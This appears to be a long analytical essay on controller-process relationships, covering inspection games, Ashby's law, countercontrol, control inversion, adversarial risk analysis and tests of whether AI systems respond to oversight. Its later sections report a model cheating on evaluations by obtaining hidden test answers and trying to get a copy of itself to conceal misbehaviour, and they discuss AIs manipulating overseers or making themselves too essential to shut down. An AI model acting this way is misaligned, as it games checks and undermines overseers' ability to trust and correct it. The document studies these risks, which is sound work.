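An ordinary control structure shows that a report goes from the firm to the inspector. It does not show which of her beliefs the report supports, or which decision would change if the belief were wrong. If the analyst draws the process as a second controller, the diagram includes what the process believes about her and where it learned it. To represent reflexive control, the analyst has to examine her beliefs in the same way, one at a time:

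| What the inspector believes | What she decides because of it | How the process can influence the belief | A check the process does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation gains it only 0.25 | 6% inspection is enough | complies while she tries out low rates | contractors' prices for the work it would skip |
| Being caught costs it 16 | 6% inspection is enough | protests that a fine would ruin it | effects of past fines on similar firms |
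| It can violate only once in 20 periods | no inspection is needed | hides its second supplier | the suppliers' own sales records |
| It would still comply if she came less often | she lowers the rate permanently | complies throughout the trial | responses of firms that did not know about the trial |

The third row matters for worst-case design too, since it concerns what the process is able to do.

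Two sources cannot check each other if the process supplies both. An inspector might read in a trade journal that a firm has no reason to cut corners, and hear the same from an industry association, when both are repeating what the firm told them. The analyst therefore has to trace each belief to whoever made the original observation.

Checks on aims are usually harder to find than checks on physical quantities, because an inspector mostly infers aims from behaviour, which the process chooses. The best checks are probably on the circumstances that give the process its aims. For example, how much a factory saves by not cleaning its filters depends on wages and the price of new filters, and the inspector can find out both without asking the factory or watching it.

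If no check is available, the control structure should also record that, so that the inspector can choose a policy that does not depend on the belief. Suppose she knows for certain only that the process gains less than 4 from a violation. She can inspect half the time and lose 0.5 per period, whatever the process leads her to believe about the exact figure. If an independent estimate showed that the gain was no more than 1, she could safely reduce the rate to just over 20%, so the estimate would be worth obtaining for up to about 0.3 per period.

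## The view that a control hierarchy is the wrong model

In every version of the inspection example so far, the inspector gets in when she decides to visit. The process may hide a violation or mislead her about its aims, but it cannot lock the gate or have her dismissed. Anyone who places one box above another in a control structure makes a similar assumption. Some work in cybernetics, psychology and AI safety suggests that the assumption fails if the lower party is capable enough.

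The objection is that the downward arrow assumes the controller has enough power, and acts soon enough, for its commands to matter, and that the process cannot take this power away. This is different from assuming obedience, which Leveson and Thomas deny that the arrow does. An engineer can check these assumptions for a valve before the plant opens. But when the process is as capable as its controller, whether they hold is what the analysis was supposed to determine.

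### Ashby's law

Ashby, the cybernetician whose conditions for control Thomas uses, published the law of requisite variety in 1956, under which a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require. *Ashby Ch 11*, an online rewrite of his chapter, explains the law as a game played on a table of letters. Player D picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet.

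| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose that only *a* is acceptable. R can always get it by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. No letter appears twice in a column, so R needs a different response for each disturbance. Without γ, it couldn't get *a* against disturbance 3.

With too few responses, some of the variety in the disturbances reaches the outcome. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, from the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, gives the formula

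V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D), V(R) and V(E) measure the variety of disturbances, responses and outcomes on a logarithmic scale. K is buffering, which reduces variety without any action by the regulator, as thick walls do for the temperature of a room. With eight disturbances, two responses and no buffering, at least four different outcomes remain.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) apply Ashby's law of requisite variety to AI. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and argue that only the second counts. A powerful heater may fail to keep a house warm in a blizzard if someone has set it never to run at full power. Timing also matters, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however strong the heater is. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby (1958)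 connected his law with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. The channel's capacity is limited, so an overseer who corrects errors more slowly than they arrive will leave some uncorrected, even if every correction is perfect.

If a process can generate more moves than its controller has responses, the law implies that some moves will succeed. The game also favours the regulator, R, who sees the disturbance before responding. If R had to choose first, having all three responses would not help, because every column contains a *c*. Volkswagen's software had the advantage of moving second against the emissions regulator, because it waited for a test to begin.

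### Countercontrol

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described a different problem, which he called countercontrol, in the 1953 chapter *Personal Control*. People often find being controlled unpleasant and may act on the controller in return. Someone forced off the pavement by a fallen branch probably won't get angry, but they may well shout at a group of idle people blocking the way. Skinner's explanation is that, in the past, shouting has only worked on people.

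Countercontrol can be aggressive or consist of ignoring or avoiding the controller, as Spencer, King and colleagues (2022) explain in *Countercontrol*. One of Skinner's examples is a child whose crying gets a response from a caregiver who wants it to stop. Delprato (2002) concludes more generally in *Countercontrol in behavior analysis* that human behaviour is both controlled and controlling. Skinner applied this even to his laboratory, where the apparatus obviously controls the pigeon. In a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's website, he warns that "we must not overlook the control exerted by the pigeon".

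None of this requires the controlled party to predict anything. The child may repeat what worked last time, which makes it adaptive, like the bacteria in the hospital, but not necessarily strategic. So a process can influence its controller long before it is able to plan to do so.

Countercontrol is weaker evidence against the hierarchy itself. Spencer and colleagues say that researchers have hardly studied it, so nobody has good figures for how often it succeeds. Although the pigeon influences the experimenter, only the experimenter can end the experiment. A control structure with a second loop can represent both the pigeon's influence and the experimenter's power to end the experiment. A critic who wants to show that the hierarchy is wrong has to explain how the experimenter could lose that power.

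### Control inversion

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not keep control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He says meaningful control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a growing company. The staff get through 50 hours of work during a one-hour meeting, and nearly a year of work while the executive takes a week's holiday. The reports on the executive's desk are always out of date, and most decisions can't wait for a signature. The real gap might be larger. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre suggested that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people.

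Aguirre gives three arguments. Control puts people in conflict with something faster and better at strategy, so whatever limits they set at first would eventually fail. Even if the system shared their goals perfectly, people couldn't follow its reasoning well enough for their control to be meaningful. And competition gives companies a reason to delegate more and more. He concludes that such a system would absorb its owners' power instead of adding to it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that AI agents might do this by manipulating overseers into giving them more freedom, or by making themselves so essential to power grids and financial systems that switching them off would be too harmful.

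A slow controller can still deter violations. An inspector who can check only one action in 50 can do so if the process loses more than 49 times as much by being caught as it gains from a violation. If she can check only one in 500, the loss must be more than 499 times the gain. The executive's position is hopeless only if the staff also have different goals and little to lose. Aguirre's argument is therefore strongest when the process has little incentive to comply, as with an agent that might permanently escape.

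### A contest or a negotiation

If neither side can command the other, a designer needs a different model of their relationship. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a contest in which a power-seeking AI would try to defeat the people who wanted to contain it, unlike contamination, which may be hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or avoid the cleaners. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful, arguing from evolutionary biology and game theory that powerful parties can settle their relations without such a contest, and that even an AI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or keep out of their way. Skinner also thought that control and its disadvantages could reach a "steady state", although he was describing people who control one another in a group.

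A small change to the inspection example shows what a bargaining model adds. Suppose the process can refuse all inspections for a period at a cost of *c* to itself, perhaps in lawyers' fees. If it refuses, it violates and gains 1 − *c*, while the inspector loses 10. If it allows inspections and the inspector has committed to inspecting just over 20% of the time, it complies and gets 0. So it refuses whenever *c* is less than 1.

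At *c* = 0.4, the process gains 0.6 per period by refusing inspections. The inspector could instead pay it to accept them. It would agree to any payment above 0.6 per period, and she would benefit from paying up to about 9.8, because access reduces her loss from 10 to 0.2. If they split the difference, she pays 5.2.

The control structure would show the same downward arrow marked "inspect" at *c* = 3 and at *c* = 0.4, even though inspection needs no payment at 3 and works at 0.4 only for as long as she pays. The bargaining model also shows that the process has a reason to look for cheaper ways to refuse, and that keeping *c* above 1 is worth up to 5.2 per period to her.

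A bargain lasts only while each side has something the other needs and cannot take. If the process could take the inspector's budget, it would have no reason to accept an offer. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that a much more capable newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and that formal checks then make little difference. The hopeful argument assumes that both parties remain powerful, which Aguirre doubts.

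Chin and colleagues suggest an alternative to both commanding an AI and bargaining with it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people could stay in control of what matters to them without controlling the AI. For example, a town that can run its own water supply by hand keeps control of it even if the town has no authority over an AI company. Under this definition, people could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI systems accidentally disrupted the water supply.

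### Enforcing limits takes less variety

Defenders of STAMP can reply that Ashby's law is less demanding than it seems, because a controller only has to keep a process within limits, not dictate what it does inside them. Suppose that both *a* and *b* are acceptable in Ashby's table, so R only has to avoid *c*. R can then answer disturbances 1 and 2 with α and disturbance 3 with β, and no longer needs γ. In larger cases the controller can need far fewer responses, since one locked door blocks every plan that depends on walking through it. Chin and colleagues similarly note that a delivery company needn't care whether a driver learns the guitar after work.

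Another Principia Cybernetica entry, also titled *The Law of Requisite Variety*, goes further with the example of a bacterium looking for food. The bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, but these two actions are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

But a strategic process, unlike a poison acting on bacteria, can study its opponent. If it can also act on the limit itself, that adds a row to the table in which every response may lead to *c*. A prisoner, for example, may bribe the guard or copy the key. The controller then has to match the variety of possible attacks on the door, which may be much greater than the variety of ways through it. In the worst-case example, the guarantee would fail if the process found a way to reduce *U* below *W*. The reply therefore works for limits the process can't change, such as the top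 speed of a small robot, but not for limits that depend on a person it can persuade or a regulator it can capture.

Chin and colleagues argue that tight rules, which keep a subordinate under control, also usually reduce its ability to deal with the unexpected. Managers who restrict skilled workers too closely may lose the solutions they hired those workers to find. A company that uses a very capable AI agent presumably wants it to handle problems that nobody foresaw, and a rival with looser limits may get more from the same agent. The company may then loosen its own limits even if the agent has done nothing to cause this.

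### Managers who know less than their staff

Chief executives control organisations of thousands of people, though such an organisation knows and can do far more than the person who runs it. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have applied STPA to such cases, in which a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one through a hierarchy. Chin and colleagues explain that a delivery company sets rules and offers bonuses, rather than steering each truck, so that drivers who pursue their own goals also deliver the parcels on time.

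Managers can also use some employees to check others, so the variety available to the regulator includes the staff's own. Skinner observed that even a tyrant or the strongest bully usually yields to the whole group eventually. This is a good reason to reject the idea that a controller must be cleverer than what it controls.

It is less reassuring if the staff can change who controls them. Chin and colleagues use the example of a union, which gives drivers more options and which management sees as a source of misaligned goals. Companies with unions still deliver parcels, but the law limits what either side can do, and the drivers need their wages. The hierarchy survives, with negotiation as part of it, because neither side can rewrite the law alone. An AI system that could influence legislators as well as its managers would not face the same restraint. Copies of one system that shared an aim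 would also be poor checks on each other.

A subordinate that behaves well while weak may not continue to do so once it has more options, either. Chin and colleagues observe that a party with more options often begins to want things previously out of reach. Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems may differ from people in speed, how hard they optimise, and how widely they can deceive. They accept that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge from running a company.

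### A structure that nobody can complete

Barrett and colleagues consider the possibility that very advanced AI can't be controlled at all. They say that even then, trying to model a control structure for it could help designers see that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it.

An analyst could test this with Aguirre's five requirements. Overriding a decision, for example, requires a command that arrives before the action it is meant to stop. If an agent acts within a second and the staff need a minute to understand what it is doing, the analyst will find no command that meets this requirement. A critic of the hierarchy might call this a failure of the model, while a designer would say that the model helped find a missing control before anyone got hurt. To that extent, an analyst could reach Aguirre's conclusion by using the hierarchy.

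A gap in the diagram is more informative than a finished diagram, because anyone can draw an arrow labelled "shut down" whether or not the system would respond. But some gaps reflect only what the analyst doesn't know, as with the control actions for which Carlucci and colleagues could find no named owner. Barrett and colleagues did not design their framework to decide whether companies should train or deploy more capable systems, so this use of it is a suggestion they have not developed.

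This reply holds up better than the others against a process that can change its controller, because the analysis is done before the system exists to interfere with it. However, designers would have to repeat the analysis after deployment. For example, an agent that has become essential to a bank's payments may have made shutdown too disruptive to use, even though the command still works.

Somebody must also be able to act on the analysis. Aguirre accepts that developers might be able to build controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems and expanding the systems' capabilities gradually, but he thinks this would require them to reverse their current priorities almost completely. A company that expects a rival to build the system anyway may agree with the analysis and still build it. In that case, the missing control is one level higher, between the company and whoever could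 stop it.

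## When knowing the process's aims changes the design

As long as the inspector can still get through the gate, she has to choose how often to visit. The views considered so far range from never to always, and they differ mainly over whether she should rely on her beliefs about the process's aims.

### What each controller had to know

Five controllers face the same process, which gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 when an inspection catches it:

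| Controller | Inspection rate | Loss she expects | Loss she gets | What she has to be right about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a passive process | 0% | 0.5 | 10 | violations stay at 5% whatever she does |
| Designs for the worst case | 100% | 1 | 1 | what the process can do, and that inspections always catch it |
| Chooses at the same time as the process | 20% | 1 | 1 | the process's gain and penalty |
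| Commits first | just over 20% | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | the gain and penalty, and that the process believes her |
| Commits first, wrongly believing that the gain is 0.25 | 6% | 0.06 | 9.46 | the same |

The third controller gains nothing from knowing the process's aims and loses as much as the one who inspects every time without knowing them. The fourth gains 0.8 per period from this knowledge because she can commit.

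The first and last controllers have similar losses for different reasons. The first ignores the process's aims, while the last relies on a wrong estimate of them. The worst-case controller is protected from both errors, but it is still vulnerable to errors about what the process can do, such as how well it can conceal violations.

How sure about the aims does a controller have to be before she gives up constant inspection? Suppose she commits to inspecting with probability *p*, and there is a chance *e* that this rate won't deter the process, which will then violate every period. Her expected loss is

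*p* + (1 − *p*) × 10*e*.

This is less than 1 if *e* is below 10%, whatever *p* is. Each time she stays away she saves 1 and risks 10, so she needs to be at least 90% sure that the process will comply. The 10% threshold is the same as for a passive process, but she can't predict from her records how a strategic one will respond to a new inspection rate.

The more harm a missed violation does, the more confident the inspector needs to be about the firm's aims before she skips an inspection. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 10, she should inspect every time unless the chance that she is wrong about those aims is below one in 10,000. Probably no one could know a firm's aims that well, let alone an AI system's.

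### When the aims stop mattering

The incentive design approaches the worst-case design as the penalty on the process falls. With a penalty of 4, the inspector has to inspect 20% of the time. If the penalty falls to 0.25, perhaps because the firm is nearly bankrupt and can't pay a larger fine, she has to inspect 80% of the time, and her loss rises from 0.2 to 0.8. With no penalty, she has to inspect all the time, and her loss is 1. Even constant inspection then gives the process no reason to prefer complying, but this doesn't add to her loss because she catches every violation.

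For a process with gain *g* and penalty *L*, commitment saves the controller *L*/(*g* + *L*) per period compared with constant inspection. If she would otherwise inspect every period, learning the process's aims is worth at most that much to her.

The views also agree when inspection costs very little. If an automatic monitor costs 0.01 per period and catches every violation, the inspector can leave it running, because even perfect knowledge of the process's aims would save her only 0.008.

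The process's aims also don't matter, as Young and Leveson say, if a control makes the harmful action impossible, as the mechanical limiter on the centrifuges does. They do matter for random inspection at just over 20%, which would miss nearly four in five violations if the process went ahead anyway. Almost all of the protection comes from deterring violations, so a change in the process's aims can remove it even if the inspections stay the same.

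Young and Leveson are right about whether a perfect lock works, but the inspector may still need to know the process's aims to decide whether to buy one. Suppose the lock costs 0.6 per period. If the process is passive and violates 5% of the time, she shouldn't buy it, because the expected harm is only 0.5. If the process is strategic and loses 4 when caught, random inspection is cheaper, at 0.2. If it loses only 0.25 when caught, random inspection costs 0.8, so she should buy the lock.

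### The bioterrorism dispute

Risk analysts have argued over a similar question about terrorists. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of an attack with each of 28 biological agents, to help the government decide where to spend its biodefence budget. DHS used an event tree, a branching diagram that engineers use to analyse accidents at nuclear reactors and similar plants. Each fork represents an uncertain event, and analysts assign each branch a probability. Some forks in the DHS tree represented terrorists' decisions, such as the choice of a target, and experts supplied probabilities for those too.

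In 2008 the US National Research Council, which reviewed the assessment at DHS's request, objected that it treated an intelligent adversary's choices as chance events. The council argued that the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The experts' probabilities reflected past events, but terrorists look ahead and adjust their plans to any weakness they see. The committee also reported mathematical errors and needless complexity, and it advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

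The same report, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, proposes and compares three other kinds of model. The first keeps the tree but assumes that terrorists always choose the option with the highest expected damage. In the second, the defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then uses what it has bought to limit the damage. The third uses game theory and lets the consequences vary at random.

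The second model uses worst-case design, and the committee accepts that it is very conservative. It assumes that terrorists want to maximise whatever damage the defender wants to minimise. The committee cites a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence for this assumption, and adds that a terrorist with some other aim would only leave the defender better off. The model's guarantee to the defender therefore doesn't depend on knowing terrorists' real aims, even though the committee criticised DHS for failing to model their decisions.

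In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) complained that the committee's models amounted to worst-case planning. DHS argued that terrorists were unlikely to know which choices would do the most harm, since even after a decade of modelling the US government could not always predict how much harm an attack would do. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which DHS said nobody had.

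Attackers who misjudge their options do no more harm than the worst case allows for, so the possibility of such mistakes is a weak objection to the models on safety grounds. It is a stronger objection to using them to allocate a limited budget, because money spent against an attack that no terrorist would think of isn't available for one they might try.

DHS also denied ignoring terrorists' intelligence. Its experts had discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making before giving their probabilities, and DHS said one committee member had agreed that experts could take these into account. But if nobody has data on what terrorists expect from an attack, the experts presumably had to guess at this too.

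Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) developed the defence further in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They were not neutral, since Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and two of his co-authors, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, had polled risk experts for the department's reply. They agree that terrorists may adapt to defences, and suggest that game theory could help analysts deal with this. But they hold that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that judgements about terrorists are not fundamentally different in this respect from those about storms or machines. They therefore keep the usual formula, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences.

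The inspection example suggests that whether a probability changes with the defence matters more than whether it is an input or an output. If an expert tells the inspector that the process will certainly violate at inspection rates below 20% and never above, she can use this as an input and choose the right rate. A single probability of 5% would not be enough. DHS wanted its assessment both to rank the biological agents and to guide investment. A single set of probabilities might be adequate for the ranking, but to guide investment the experts would have to reconsider the probabilities for each proposed defence.

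### What the adversary can find out

Knowing the adversary's aims may still not be enough. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered Ezell and colleagues with invented examples. Gerald Brown had served on the National Research Council's committee, so this side was not neutral either.

In one example, a terrorist can attack either target A or target B and cares only about succeeding. At the start, both sides believe that an attack has a 30% chance of success at A and a 60% chance at B. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can spend its whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or divide the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target.

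B looks like the obvious choice for the terrorist, so the defender might put everything into defending against it. But the terrorist may be able to investigate before choosing. If he finds out that B would fail, he will try A. The expected deaths depend on what he can learn:

| What the terrorist can find out | Defend only against B | Divide the budget |
|---|---|---|
| nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
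| whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| whether each would succeed (he picks A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The attacker has the same aim in every row, and the defender knows it exactly. The best defence changes only because the attacker knows different things when he chooses. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should divide the budget if it wants to limit the worst result, and Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust decision. If the attacker could in fact learn nothing, dividing the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best defence for that case.

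Brown and Cox also show that an analysis can make its own predictions wrong if the attacker can read it. Suppose the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. A terrorist who has seen the list might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two because they seem too hard, and so choose the third. A terrorist who reasons this way will never carry out the two attacks ranked most likely, however the experts order the list.

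In another example, past attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so the defender is inclined to strengthen its defences against A. But the records combine two groups of attackers. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary ones succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. B is easier for both groups, and A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If better defences against A push attackers towards B, those who switch will succeed about twice as often, whichever group they belong to. As with the inspector's 5%, the records are accurate but reflect choices that the new defence would change.

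### Adversarial risk analysis

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines statistical risk analysis with game theory to avoid some of the demands of both. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (2009), by the same researchers, criticises game theory for assuming that both sides know each other's situation and know that this knowledge is shared. A game may also have several equilibria, with nothing to show which one will occur.

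In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst instead advises one side. She assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants, what he can do, what he believes and how he reasons (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2022, in the overview *Adversarial risk analysis*). She then solves the problem from his point of view under each possibility, which gives her a probability for each of his actions. She uses these probabilities to choose her own action.

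For example, suppose the inspector knows that the penalty is 4 and that the process knows its own gain. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the gain is 1, a 28% chance that it is 2 and a 2% chance that it is 5. If she can commit, she can work out the probability of a violation at each inspection rate:

| Inspection rate | Probability that the process violates | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
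| 0% | 100% | 10 |
| just over 20% | 30% | 2.6 |
| just over 33% | 2% | 0.47 |
| just over 56% | 0% | 0.56 |

She should inspect just over a third of the time and accept a small risk that the process will violate anyway. The probability of a violation is an output of the model, as the National Research Council wanted, and it changes with her policy. If she planned only for the most likely gain, she would inspect just over 20% of the time and her expected loss would be more than five times as high.

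She can also allow for the possibility that the process doesn't reason about her at all. Suppose it is either passive, with a 5% violation rate, or the strategic process from the original example. If she inspects just over 20% of the time, her expected loss is 0.6 with the passive process and 0.2 with the strategic one. If she never inspects, her expected loss is 0.5 with the passive process and 10 with the strategic one. She should therefore inspect unless she is about 99% sure that the process is passive.

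The method's weakness is that its answer can depend heavily on small probabilities. If the chance of a gain of 5 were 4% instead of 2%, and the chance of a gain of 2 were two percentage points lower, the inspector should inspect 56% of the time. She would need very good evidence to tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance. A process can reduce inspections just by making her think a high gain is slightly less likely. She also can't assign a sensible probability to an ability she has never thought of.

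DHS kept its basic approach. It had said that it would explore other models, and in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* it promised to adopt the recommendations it found credible. But its 2011 assessments of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear terrorism still used probabilistic risk assessment, according to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015). That working draft cites Ezell and colleagues for the method and calls the National Research Council's report the most comprehensive and critical review of the method. DHS classified the likelihoods, so outsiders can't check how they would change with a new defence.

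Brown and Cox report that the US military assesses infrastructure against worst-case attacks, based on what an adversary can do. Adversarial risk analysis seems to have influenced research more than government. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* applies the method to monitoring websites, but notes that most work on such decisions still uses game theory.

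### Choosing the safer model

A controller can safely assume a passive process if the control physically prevents the harm, or if the records come from the policy the controller intends to keep. Otherwise, wrongly assuming the process is passive is much worse than wrongly assuming it is strategic. In the example, the first error leaves the inspector 9.8 worse off per period, and the second only 0.1. An inspector who isn't sure should therefore treat the process as strategic.

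Worst-case design is safer when the harm from a missed violation would far outweigh the burden of the control, or when most of the evidence about the process's aims comes from the process itself. The designer has to know what the process can do and have enough resources to protect against all of it. If she doesn't, worst-case design may not help her much, as with the inspector who had only 30 inspections for 100 processes.

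That inspector would be safer relying on incentives. She needs a process with something to lose, a commitment that the process believes, and an upper limit on the process's gain, obtained from a source it doesn't control. *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* similarly recommends game theory for an adversary whose objectives and capabilities are known. An inspector who could afford to check everything would use incentives mainly to save money, accepting some risk of being wrong about the process's aims.

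Adversarial risk analysis suits a controller who has independent evidence that narrows down the process's aims but doesn't settle them. She can test the policy it recommends by treating the most dangerous possible aims as a few times more likely and repeating the analysis. If the recommendation changes a great deal, she should choose a policy that also protects her against those aims.

A controller can use different models for different kinds of violation. For example, a factory inspector could require an interlock on a valve that might release toxic gas, and visit at random to check the exhaust filters. She would need to know how much the factory saves by leaving its filters dirty. As long as nobody at the factory can bypass the interlock, she wouldn't need to know whether anyone wants to open the valve.

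## Whether AI systems respond to how they are overseen

In the inspection example, a controller who is about 99% sure that a process is passive can stop inspecting, and one who is less sure should treat it as strategic. That certainty is easy to reach for a boiler but much harder for an AI system, because its developers train its behaviour instead of writing it line by line. They can't tell from the code how the system would respond to a new inspection rule, so they have to test it.

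### Changing the policy and keeping the task

The definition of a strategic process suggests a policy-change test, in which the tester keeps the controller's actions the same and changes what the process believes about the controller's policy. With an AI system, the tester can set the same task twice, say something different each time about how someone will check the work, and see whether the behaviour differs by more than chance.

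The two accounts of oversight given to the system should differ only in the policy they describe. If only one account warns that auditors will read the work, the system may also infer from it what the developer cares about, and might work more carefully for that reason alone, as a driver may slow down at a sign about schoolchildren whether or not there is a camera. It is better for both accounts to say that someone reads the work and to vary only the rate, such as one piece in 100 or one in two. A system that was responding only to the reminder would probably behave much the same at either rate.

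Trying several rates would also show something about the system's aims. If it begins to comply at an announced rate of 20%, it treats getting caught as four times as bad as a violation is good. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a related case, in which a doctor adapts prescriptions to changes in the patients' diseases. Someone who can't observe the diseases can still work out how common they are, and which causes which, by changing them and watching what the doctor prescribes. In simulations, this method identified the causes with high accuracy, even when the simulated decision-makers adapted rather poorly.

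Rare misbehaviour takes many runs to study. If a system breaks the rules in 5% of tasks when it expects no checks and 1% when it expects them, about 280 runs in each condition will usually reveal the difference. If the rates are 0.17% and half of that, the tester needs about 28,000 runs in each condition.

A negative result is hard to interpret. The system may be passive, or it may not have believed the tester. It may also have detected that the tester was comparing two conditions, in which case a strategic system with something to hide would have a reason to behave well in both. A positive result is more informative, but it doesn't show that the system opposes its controllers, because a flight crew that prepares for an expected instruction would also produce a positive result.

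### Mice, rocks and thermostats

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader version of this test to define an agent. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size may block a pipe as well as a valve would, but it won't adapt if someone fits a wider pipe. A firm, by contrast, will probably change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

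Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. In an ordinary causal graph, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it eats. The same graph would describe a wind-up toy that always sets off to the right.

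Kenton and colleagues separate the two by adding a second node for each variable, called a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that produces the variable. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of the cheese being in each place. The experimenter changes one mechanism, keeps the others fixed, and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse's rule changes, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. The toy's rule stays the same and gets no arrow. Most physical mechanisms don't respond either. For example, moving the cheese doesn't make the ice more slippery.

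Further experiments show that the mouse's goal is the cheese and that its position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. The mouse also responds to changes in the ice, but only while its position affects whether it eats. If the experimenter breaks that link, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice.

In the inspection example, the inspection rate is a mechanism, and the policy-change test checks for one arrow from that rate to the process's decision rule. A tester could break a link here too, by announcing that inspections no longer carry a penalty. If the process still behaved better at high inspection rates, it would be responding to something about inspection other than the penalty.

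Kenton and colleagues also draw the graph for an agent whose decisions a person can override. The graph has an arrow from the rule for overriding to the agent's decision rule, because an agent that ignored what it knew about overrides would generally do worse. Developers who train a system to do well at a task, and let it learn how people intervene, should therefore expect it to take intervention into account, even if it isn't hostile.

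Whether something counts as an agent can depend on whether the analyst includes the process that made it. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, because the policy no longer changes once training ends. Likewise, Volkswagen could adapt to a change in emissions tests, but its software for recognising the tests could not do so alone. Current language models fit this distinction less neatly, since a model can read about a new inspection rule in the middle of a task and act on it without further training.

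The formal procedure needs strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can change every mechanism. It also merges agents with the same goal. In an example with a person and a robot assistant, it assigns all the decisions to one agent, and it would presumably do the same for copies of an AI system that had the same goal. If the analyst leaves out a decision-maker, the procedure labels whatever that decision-maker directly affects as a decision. For example, an analyst who left out Volkswagen's engineers might conclude that the car was making the decisions.

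### Agents that tried to beat the scorer

In many tests of AI systems, the controller is an automatic scorer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 software tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies, and it detected more with this model than with any other public model in the same set-up (METR, 2026). In some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

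The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

This is evidence of a goal, in the limited sense that the model pursued a passing score by means the task ruled out. METR also saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment, so it had some idea of what was checking it. But the evaluation didn't vary what the model believed about those checks. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, though new wording might change what a model is trying to do as easily as what checks it expects.

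OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealing evidence from overseers is a form of opposition, whatever its reason. METR still found the overall picture partly reassuring, because a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably detect something worse. But METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to evade detection. A fall in recorded violations is therefore ambiguous, as it was for the inspector who found violations in 5% of periods. The evaluation was not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the text, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

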